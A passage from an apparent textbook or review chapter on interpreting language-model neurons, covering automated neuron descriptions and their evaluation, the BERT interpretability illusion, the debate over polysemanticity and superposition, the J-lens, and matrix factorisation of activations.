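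A neuron's top-ranked words could have little to do with its effect, so Geva and colleagues also tried using the rankings to change GPT-2's behaviour. They picked ten neurons whose top words included "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When they instead chose ten neurons using an automatic toxicity rating, the share fell only to 52.7%, so a list of harmless words does not guarantee a large effect.

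Projection onto the vocabulary also skips every later layer. A neuron in layer 6 may matter mainly because neurons in layer 10 respond to its output, which a list of words would not show. To describe a neuron's outputs, *ADAG* (2026) instead gives a language model a set of prompts with possible next tokens and a score for how much the neuron promoted or suppressed each token. The resulting description applies to that set of prompts. A separate description covers what activates the neuron.

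Describing both inputs and outputs can matter. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI reported using methods developed for neurons to describe features from sparse autoencoders. One feature in a Pythia model was active on an apparently random mix of function words and punctuation. The language model used to describe it could not find a pattern in these texts, but the feature's top output words were "her", "she" and "herself".

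### One BERT neuron on four datasets

Interpreting a neuron by the inputs that activate it can give different results depending on which texts the analyst searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be misleading. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT base, taken from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia sentences, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final block's output vector at the special token that represents the whole sentence. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of this vector, not feed-forward hidden units.

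The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering passages began with a date and described historical events, and those from the novels described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. An analyst who had only one of these datasets would have had a clear description of the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

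To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction in the same space, and some contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set.

| | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
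| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The 25 sets include all four datasets, so this average probably comes from only a few neurons.

Neurons were no more meaningful than random directions. This is unsurprising for the coordinates of a block output, but it may not hold for hidden units. The advice about datasets applies to hidden units too. Both studies by Geva's group, for instance, took their activating text only from Wikipedia.

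Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes:

1. **The datasets differ.** Each occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The sentences farthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset.
2. **Neighbouring sentences are similar.** BERT places related sentences close together. If the top sentences for a neuron are also neighbours, they will share a topic even if the neuron has nothing to do with it. Sets in which annotators saw a pattern did show more of this clustering than sets in which they saw none.
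3. **People see patterns too easily.** One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

Unusual sentences add to the problem. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others filled 48% of the top places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these outliers.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. Roughly a quarter of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend within a single dataset, but only 1.9% showed it in all four. Chance would produce 1.7% in one dataset and almost none in all four.

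Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a description on several datasets. If it holds on only one, the analyst should name that dataset in the description.

### Descriptions written by language models

At the pace of the 2022 study, in which annotating one output vector took 8.5 minutes, describing all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B would take a person more than 30 years of full-time work. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) handed the job to GPT-4 in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which covers all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, summarise the procedure:

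1. Run about 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and collect the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the activation of every token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description, without the activations, to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, and ask it to predict the activation of every token in new texts.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

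The correlation is called the simulation score. A score of 1 means the description was enough to predict the rises and falls in the neuron's activation perfectly, and a score of 0 means it was no help.

Bills and colleagues also had a stricter score, based on what happens to GPT-2's predictions when the simulated activations replace the real ones:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D is the average change in the predictions, and D(mean) is the change when the neuron's mean activation replaces the real values. This score took a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

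More than 1,000 neurons had a score of at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models. In layer 10, the average was 0.147. Bills and colleagues then looked for better directions in the same layer by alternately writing a description and adjusting the direction to fit it, which raised the average to 0.718. The directions scored much higher than the neurons, but the search maximised the same score that was used to evaluate it.

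A simulation score also concerns only the input side. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on full stops. It might cause later layers to capitalise the next word, or it might help count sentences, and the same description would fit both cases.

### Stricter tests of the best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on every input that fits the description and on no others. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted the description, and they searched a large corpus for sentences in which the neuron was active.

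On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the examples on which the neurons were active (recall). The mean F1 was 0.56. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this group, neurons with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

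The test is harsh in that it counts any activation above zero. A neuron that responds strongly to days of the week and very weakly to many other words would score badly, even though the description "days of the week" captures most of what the neuron contributes.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "years 2000 and 2001". The score uses five texts with top activations and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the random texts does is

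1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%

In the other 99.5% of cases, nothing in the test can expose the error.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects their descriptions suggest. If a group of neurons represents years, copying its activations from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. The tasks covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. Neurons picked by their GPT-4 scores generally did no better than random ones, with a partial exception for numbers. Neurons picked by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words did far better. So some neurons did affect the answers, but the descriptions were not a reliable way to identify them. No single neuron was enough to change an answer in any of the tasks.

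Part of the trouble is that many descriptions are too vague to test precisely. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", and a description like "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether pasta counts.

### Every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce described every feed-forward neuron in the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Because the model is gated, they gave each neuron two descriptions, one for its most positive activations and one for its most negative. For one neuron, the positive examples include "east coast", "Eastern" and a timestamp with New York's time-zone offset, while the negative ones mention Portland and Puget Sound. The texts came from chats as well as web pages, which partly provides the safeguard that Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend.

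The main improvement was to write many descriptions and keep the best. A version of GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned for the task, wrote 25 candidates for each sign of each neuron, and a small simulator scored them on 20 top-activating texts and five random ones. The differences between candidates can be huge. An earlier version of the describing model produced these two for the same neuron in the last layer:

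- "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" (0.01)
- a list of word fragments, including "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" (0.86)

The whole job cost about $21,000, or less than 5 cents per neuron.

On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The simulator was trained on automatic descriptions, which could have favoured them, but they also scored higher with a larger model that had no such training (0.38 to 0.34). The expert, who co-wrote the paper, could revise descriptions after seeing their scores but wrote only about three per neuron. The automatic method had 25 attempts, which may explain some of its advantage.

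Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions' main weakness is their focus on the strongest activations, though they do not cover these exclusively. When they used the descriptions to investigate the model's behaviour, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no connection to the Bible.

### How detection and simulation can mislead

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. In detection, which is simpler, a language model reads the description and a few texts, then picks out the texts that activate the neuron. EleutherAI found that testing five texts took about 780 prompt tokens with detection and about 24,000 with simulation. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a typical detection prompt, which lists ten snippets and states that exactly five activate the neuron, so guessing would get half of them right.

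Both tests depend on the choice of texts. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A hypothetical neuron of this kind has an activation of 10 on "stop" after "don't", 4 on "stop" after "won't", and 0 everywhere else. The easy test uses five texts with the strongest activations and five random texts that don't contain "stop". The harder one uses eight texts of ten tokens, each with one "stop": two after "don't", two after "won't" and four in other contexts. The simulator predicts the same value wherever the description applies and 0 elsewhere.

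| Description | Easy: detection | Easy: simulation | Harder: detection | Harder: simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.63 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 100% | 1.00 | 75% | 0.93 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.92 |

The easy test doesn't distinguish the three descriptions. It has no examples of "stop" where the neuron is inactive, which would reveal the error in the first description, and no weak activations, which would reveal the error in the second. On the harder test, detection scores rank the descriptions correctly. The simulation score is still slightly higher for the second description than for the correct one, because large activations dominate the correlation and the simulator overestimates the weak ones. A description that is wrong about half of the texts also gets a simulation score of 0.63.

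*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) found that many commonly used scores for neuron explanations stayed the same after massive changes to the labels that mark where a concept is present.

Sampling more widely helps with descriptions that are too narrow. EleutherAI drew test texts from every tenth of the activation range and found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples did worse than those based on the whole range. Descriptions that are too broad are harder to catch, because random texts rarely include ones that fit the description but don't activate the feature. One option is to have a language model write new texts that fit the description and check whether they activate the feature. For a significant fraction of EleutherAI's descriptions, the new texts did not activate it.

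Newer tests can have the same flaw. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) has a language model compare two descriptions on a text that strongly activates the neuron. The instructions state that a description should win if any one of its themes fits, and that extra themes should not count against it. This favours descriptions that list many themes, and because the comparison includes no texts that leave the neuron inactive, the test never penalises wrong themes.

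## Deciding whether a neuron has a single meaning

A description of a neuron can fail because the describer did a poor job, or because the neuron does too many unrelated things for any short description to fit. Better tools help only in the first case. Researchers have argued for years about how many neurons have no short description, and those who returned to the question in October and November 2026 reached opposite conclusions.

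### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. In the best-known example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the Anthropic paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

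The usual explanation is superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent three features. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane of the two activations, with (1, 0) for recipes, (0.7, 0.7) for contracts and (0, 1) for baseball. When several features are present, their vectors add up.

| What is present | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
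| Contracts | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Baseball | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Recipes and baseball | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Neuron 1 responds to recipes and contracts, and neuron 2 responds to contracts and baseball, so both are polysemantic. A later layer can still distinguish the three features by using the sum of the two activations and their difference, neuron 1 minus neuron 2. A difference above 0.5 indicates recipes, a difference below −0.5 indicates baseball, and a sum above 1.2 indicates contracts. These rules fail when recipes and baseball occur together, because the activations then look like those of a contract alone. Such errors are called interference. If each feature appears independently on one token in 1,000, recipes and baseball coincide on one token in a million, so the two neurons can represent a third feature with few of these errors.

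Real layers have thousands of neurons, and a space with that many dimensions has room for far more directions than neurons if the directions only have to be nearly at right angles to each other. If each feature has its own direction, it interferes only slightly with most of the others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data and showed that the networks learn such arrangements when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

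A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, though. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as representing more features than the activations have dimensions. The two neurons that responded to singular and plural nouns don't meet this definition. Both respond to grammatical number and to something like word frequency, but those are only two features for two neurons, represented along directions that don't align with either one.

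Bricken and colleagues give an even simpler case, with one neuron that is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together, and each is followed by its own word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's word perfectly but otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three words, so its average error is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on either A or B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two words, and its error is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although one neuron making one distinction involves no superposition.

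Under superposition, an analyst who looks at single neurons is looking along the wrong directions. In the example with recipes, neither neuron detects contracts, but the sum of their activations does. Researchers who accepted this explanation turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions from the layer's activations. Bricken and colleagues used this method to learn 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons.

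### The evidence from 2023

To compare those features with the neurons, Bricken and colleagues had a co-author rate both without knowing which were which. The rubric covered how confident the rater was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the activating text and the words the unit promoted. The rater scored 412 samples of text from 162 features and neurons. The median score for features was 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it.

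Bricken and colleagues sampled evenly across the range of activations, from barely active to the maximum, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when an analyst sees only the texts that activate them most. The test is demanding, and it became central to the later dispute because researchers disagree about whether weak activations should count.

Bricken and colleagues also asked a language model to guess, from a description of the activating text, which words a unit would promote. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing, so knowing what activated a neuron was little help in predicting its effect on the output.

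All of this concerns a one-block model with 512 neurons, trained on a broad collection of text. A layer that small may have had to combine topics that a larger one could keep separate.

OpenAI's automated project got no better results on GPT-2 XL, a much larger model. Roughly 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, has since put the interpretable share at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure. Both shares depend on how well GPT-4 describes neurons as well as on the neurons themselves. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and that scores improved when researchers trained models with different activation functions. But the highest-scoring descriptions later did poorly in the stricter tests by Huang and colleagues, so even 0.3% may have been too high.

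### Cammarata's case for neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons have a purpose that people can understand. The essay counts each neuron as two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. Cammarata now thinks that earlier work in the field, including Cammarata's own, misread the evidence.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The essay describes similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

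Whether a neuron has a single meaning depends largely on how broad a single meaning can be. Cammarata's examples include a neuron for the Titanic, which activates more weakly for other voyages and steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump, which activates more weakly for MAGA hats and people around Trump. The Titanic neuron also seemed to activate on unrelated text, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The analysis tool had not shown this because it used only the preceding text.

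Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new responses that branch off from old ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last responses would call the neuron polysemantic.

This account is plausible, but it makes the 90% hard to interpret, because enough intermediate steps can connect almost any two concepts. Cammarata's partial answer is to watch neurons during training and see whether the responses appear in that order. It would also help to know how often people find equally convincing connections for random directions, since the annotators in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues saw patterns in random directions as often as in single coordinates. Cammarata acknowledges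 that the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing, and warns against putting much weight on it.

The essay gives more detailed evidence from vision models. In the last layer of the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broad categories, such as all cars, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the neurons in the smallest versions should instead have combined the most unrelated things.

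Cammarata also revisits a circuit that helped establish the idea of superposition. In InceptionV1, a feature for cars appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, and in 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted this as the network storing the car feature among those neurons for later use. But no later neuron uses that combination. According to *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata's essay also reports that layers stayed interpretable when he forced them down to very few neurons, and that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

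These results weaken the original evidence for superposition in vision models. They apply to language models only by analogy because, unlike an image classifier, a language model has to store a huge number of separate facts and phrases.

### Strong activations and roles in circuits

The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues reports more measurements, taken on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has a mixture-of-experts design. Each block contains many small feed-forward layers, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. One additional expert, the shared expert, processes every token.

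Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons the model needs at once. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations, set the other 92.2% to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by 2.9%. The neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

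If weak activations matter this little, one could argue for ignoring them when judging what a neuron means, though Bricken and colleagues include them. But a small average loss on ordinary text can hide a larger loss on rare tasks. The result also doesn't show that the strong activations have a single meaning, because a neuron could respond strongly to both recipes and contracts. Superposition works only if few features are active at a time, so we should expect sparse activations under either view. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one hidden unit could be active on each token, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

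Tigges and colleagues studied a neuron's meaning through its role in the model's computation. For many occasions when the neuron fired, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped occasions with similar connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One exception was a neuron for Colorado that had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

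This approach can identify a single meaning even when the activating texts appear mixed, because two unrelated passages may involve the same connections. It can also miss a second mode that contributes little to the neuron's total effect but matters greatly on the few texts where it occurs.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, and tested them in three ways:

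- **Detection.** Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** The researchers removed a neuron's activations, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put in activations that a language model had guessed from the description. Where the neuron was highly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
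- **Writing new text.** From the descriptions, a language model wrote passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks, because random text rarely reveals that a description is too broad. The simulation test is better because it measures an effect on the model's predictions, although it covers only strong activations. The passages written by the language model are good evidence that the descriptions capture something that activates the neurons. They can't rule out a second kind of text that activates the same neuron, because the language model writes only what the description suggests.

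### The J-lens and the vectors that neurons add

A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so Shone and Dunlap asked what that vector means to the rest of the model. They translated vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic's interpretability team introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

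Geva and colleagues compared output vectors directly with the output embeddings, which skips all later layers. The J-lens corrects for what those layers do.

Write r_ℓ,t for the residual stream after layer ℓ at token t. If we change r_ℓ,t slightly, the stream in the final layer changes too, both at token t and at every later token t′. For small changes, a matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes this relationship. The J-lens uses an average of such matrices:

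J_ℓ = average of ∂r_final,t′ / ∂r_ℓ,t

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. A vector v in layer ℓ then has one score for each word in the vocabulary:

scores = W_U J_ℓ v

W_U contains the output embeddings. Reading the whole residual stream also requires applying the model's normalisation step before W_U and converting the scores into probabilities. For a single neuron, v is its output vector, and the highest-scoring words are those the neuron makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix recovers the older method.

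The averaging matters because a vector can have different effects in different prompts. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, gives the example of a prompt asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The J-lens shows "spiders" while the model is working out the answer. Here, a push towards "spider" presumably makes the answer "eight" more likely, so a Jacobian from this prompt alone might list "eight". Few of the 1,000 prompts ask about legs, so averaging should remove the link to "eight" while keeping the link to spiders.

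The J-lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the noise to token positions with erratic gradients, which the J-lens weights the same as all other positions. Their improved version, the J++ lens, fits separate matrices to clusters of activations and learns how to combine them, mostly by discarding the bad clusters. It shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The words an analyst finds for a neuron can therefore depend on the version of the lens.

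With the J-lens, and with experiments that switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers, Shone and Dunlap revisited three common objections to studying neurons:

1. **Neurons respond to unrelated inputs.** Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.
2. **Layers encode concepts differently.** The output of a neuron kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.
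3. **Facts are spread over many neurons.** It usually did take changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

The 1% claim is much stronger than Cammarata's 90%, but also narrower. It allows a neuron to fire on any number of unrelated texts, as long as its contribution each time makes sense as one concept. It also covers only concepts that the lens can detect.

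A vector may also not have a fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to have such effects, so ordinary neurons may not behave this way. Still, the results show that a list of words for a neuron's output vector may not describe its effect at every activation, or when other neurons are active too.

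### Larger models, expert routing and unusual text

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six have a mixture-of-experts design, and the other 17 are dense, meaning every token uses the same feed-forward layers. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons per token are needed to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

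Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rises about twentyfold. This number rises in all four dense families, though by very different amounts.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
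| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Nobody can read 286,000 neuron descriptions to understand one prediction, even if every description is perfect. The counts may be somewhat too high, because they depend on ranking neurons by activation, which ignores the length of their output vectors. The comparison between sizes is also a little unfair to large models, because they start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms.

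Explaining a single choice a model makes, such as between "is" and "are", takes far fewer neurons than preserving everything it predicts. This is compatible with Arora and colleagues' finding that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders.

The study also recalculated the figure for the model that Tigges and colleagues used. Their 7.8% leaves out the shared expert, which stays fully active. With it included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking the neurons of all the active experts together reduces the share needed to 12%. So this model needs a smaller share than any size of Gemma 3, but the difference is smaller than the original figure suggests.

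In mixture-of-experts models, the strongest activations of an expert neuron fall on only a few different tokens, which makes the neuron look unusually selective, but only when it is measured on the tokens that the router sends it. For example, a neuron in an expert that mostly receives punctuation will look like a punctuation neuron whatever its own weights do. To test this, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two models with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from how the tokens were grouped.

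The study did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the effect may be weaker there. The effect also can't explain Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, a dense model without a router. The study's follow-up is meant to test that estimate by labelling neurons.

Another objection is that neurons may be easy to interpret only on ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post about the two Goodfire papers, testingthewaters (2026) argues that people want to understand models largely to explain and anticipate surprising behaviour. An explanation that works on familiar text may therefore add little to what one could learn by reading the prompt.

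The post raises the question of which texts Goodfire used and suggests five kinds to test: new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, random words, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts and similar documents that training has emphasised, and jailbreaks. It reports no experiments, but the concern is reasonable, because the BERT output coordinate seemed to be about songs in one dataset and historical events in another.

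### Superposition in the residual stream

Evidence for clean neurons need not be evidence against superposition, because the superposition could be somewhere else in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream uses something like superposition and the neurons do not. The claim is about well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with room to spare has no need to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons:

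1. Superposition in both places would cause too much noise from interference.
2. The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
3. A model could correct the errors, but the correction would probably cost more than it gained.
4. VPD, a method from Goodfire that breaks a model's weights into subcomponents, finds fewer subcomponents in use in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons.

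Llama 3.1 8B has 112 feed-forward neurons for each of the 4,096 entries in its residual stream. The neurons' output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another, so if most of them carry separate information, the stream has to compress it into overlapping directions.

Some earlier evidence that networks can compute more functions than they have neurons has also weakened. In one toy model, 50 neurons appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* shows that the model's advantage came from its noisy residual stream mixing the inputs, and disappeared without that mixing.

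A language model doesn't need one neuron per fact, because a modest number of neurons with clear meanings, such as nationality, profession and period, allows a huge number of combinations. Shone and Dunlap's third finding, that the neurons behind a fact generally stand for related concepts, fits this explanation. Models could therefore know more facts than they have neurons without superposition in the neurons, although this gap is a common argument for it.

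The best evidence against Linsefors is the "social security" result of Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, in which only the sum of three neurons identified the phrase. This result closely resembles the example with recipes and contracts. It comes from early layers, where compound words and word fragments are common, so both sides could be right about different parts of a model.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), also at Anthropic, still start from the view that neurons are polysemantic. They write in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. But they share Linsefors's concern about the stream. Suppose one neuron writes a vector and a later neuron reads along a direction that happens to overlap with it. The weights then connect the two neurons, even if they are never active together or the connection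 harms the model's predictions. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights, and expect them even between perfectly interpretable components. If so, an analyst with a correct description of every neuron still couldn't work out what the model does from its weights alone.

### The "John" neuron under three criteria

The seemingly contradictory figures in this dispute include a median score of 0 in 2023, 90% of neurons with one main job in 2026, and then 1% with two concepts at once. They differ partly because of larger models, better tools and less attention to weak activations, and partly because researchers measure different things. Some look at the text on which a neuron fires, others at its role in circuits, and others at what it adds to the output. Bricken and colleagues required a single explanation to fit both the activating text and the promoted words, which is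 harder than fitting either one alone.

The "John" neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B contributes that name both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Whether it has a single meaning depends on whether we define meaning by the name it contributes or by what the name refers to.

| What one compares | On the two prompts | Number of meanings |
|---|---|---|
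| The text on which the neuron fires | password cracking and the New Testament | two |
| Its role in circuits | probably different neurons before it, similar ones after it | one or two |
| What it adds to the output | the same vector, which favours "John" | one |

This neuron is clearly polysemantic if judged by its inputs. It activates on text about password cracking and text about the Gospels, which share only the name that comes next, John. An analyst who reads only the text before the name won't see the connection, which probably explains why the automatic description of the neuron's activations does not mention John.

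Applying the circuit criterion would require tracing the neuron's connections on both prompts. Neurons for software and security probably drive it on one prompt, and neurons for the Bible on the other. Only a few blocks remain after layer 28, so its effect on later layers is probably much the same on both prompts, making "John" more likely. The method of Tigges and colleagues might then find one mode or two, depending on how much weight it gives to the connections before and after the neuron.

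The neuron has one meaning if we judge it by what it adds, because it adds its output vector, with the sign reversed, on both prompts. The J-lens can't distinguish the two Johns, since it scores tokens and both names begin with the same token. A neuron that added "bank" for both rivers and money would also count as having a single meaning. This seems fair for "John", because the model needs the same word in both places. It is less convincing in earlier layers, where later neurons might depend on which John the text is about.

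The best criterion depends on what the analyst wants to do. Using this neuron to detect text about hacking would produce false positives on Bible studies. Switching it off to suppress "John" as the name of the password cracker would also make "John" less likely as the name of the Gospel's author. But this one neuron is enough to explain why the model assigned "John" a higher probability in either case.

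## Splitting a whole layer into learned features

The activation of the "John" neuron doesn't distinguish the password cracker from the Gospel writer. But its layer has 14,335 other neurons, and some of them are presumably active on only one of the two texts. Several methods automatically break a layer's activation vectors on many tokens into combinations of neurons that tend to recur. Unlike probes, these methods need no labels, so the analyst finds out only afterwards what each combination responds to.

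### Factorising the activations

The simplest of these methods is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Arrange the activations in a table H, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. NMF approximates it by the product of two smaller tables:

H ≈ WA

Each column of W is a factor, which gives a weight to every neuron. A contains the strength of each factor on each token. No entry of W or A may be negative, so factors cannot cancel each other out. The algorithm starts from random numbers and adjusts W and A to reduce the squared error.

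Suppose three neurons have these activations on four words:

| | he | she | queen | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Two factors reproduce the table exactly. The first has neuron weights (2, 1, 0) and a strength of 1 on "he" and "she", so it looks like a factor for pronouns. The second has weights (0, 1, 3) and a strength of 1 on "she" and "queen", so it looks like a factor for female people. "She" has both factors, so its activations are the sum of their weights, (2, 2, 3). Neuron 2 is hard to describe alone because it responds to "he", "she" and "queen", but it makes sense as part of both factors.

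Banning negative numbers makes the result readable. Without the ban, the patterns (2, 2, 3) and (2, 0, −3) would fit equally well. "He" would be half of the first plus half of the second, and "queen" would be half of the first minus half of the second.

Alammar's Ecco library applies NMF to feed-forward neurons. In one example, Alammar extracted ten factors from the first layer's activations on a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. One factor was active mainly on pronouns. Others were active at the beginning, middle or end of the passage, which suggests that some neurons respond to position. Alammar recommends using visualisations of these factors to form hypotheses and then testing them. Testing is important here because all ten factors come from a single passage, and another text might produce different ones.

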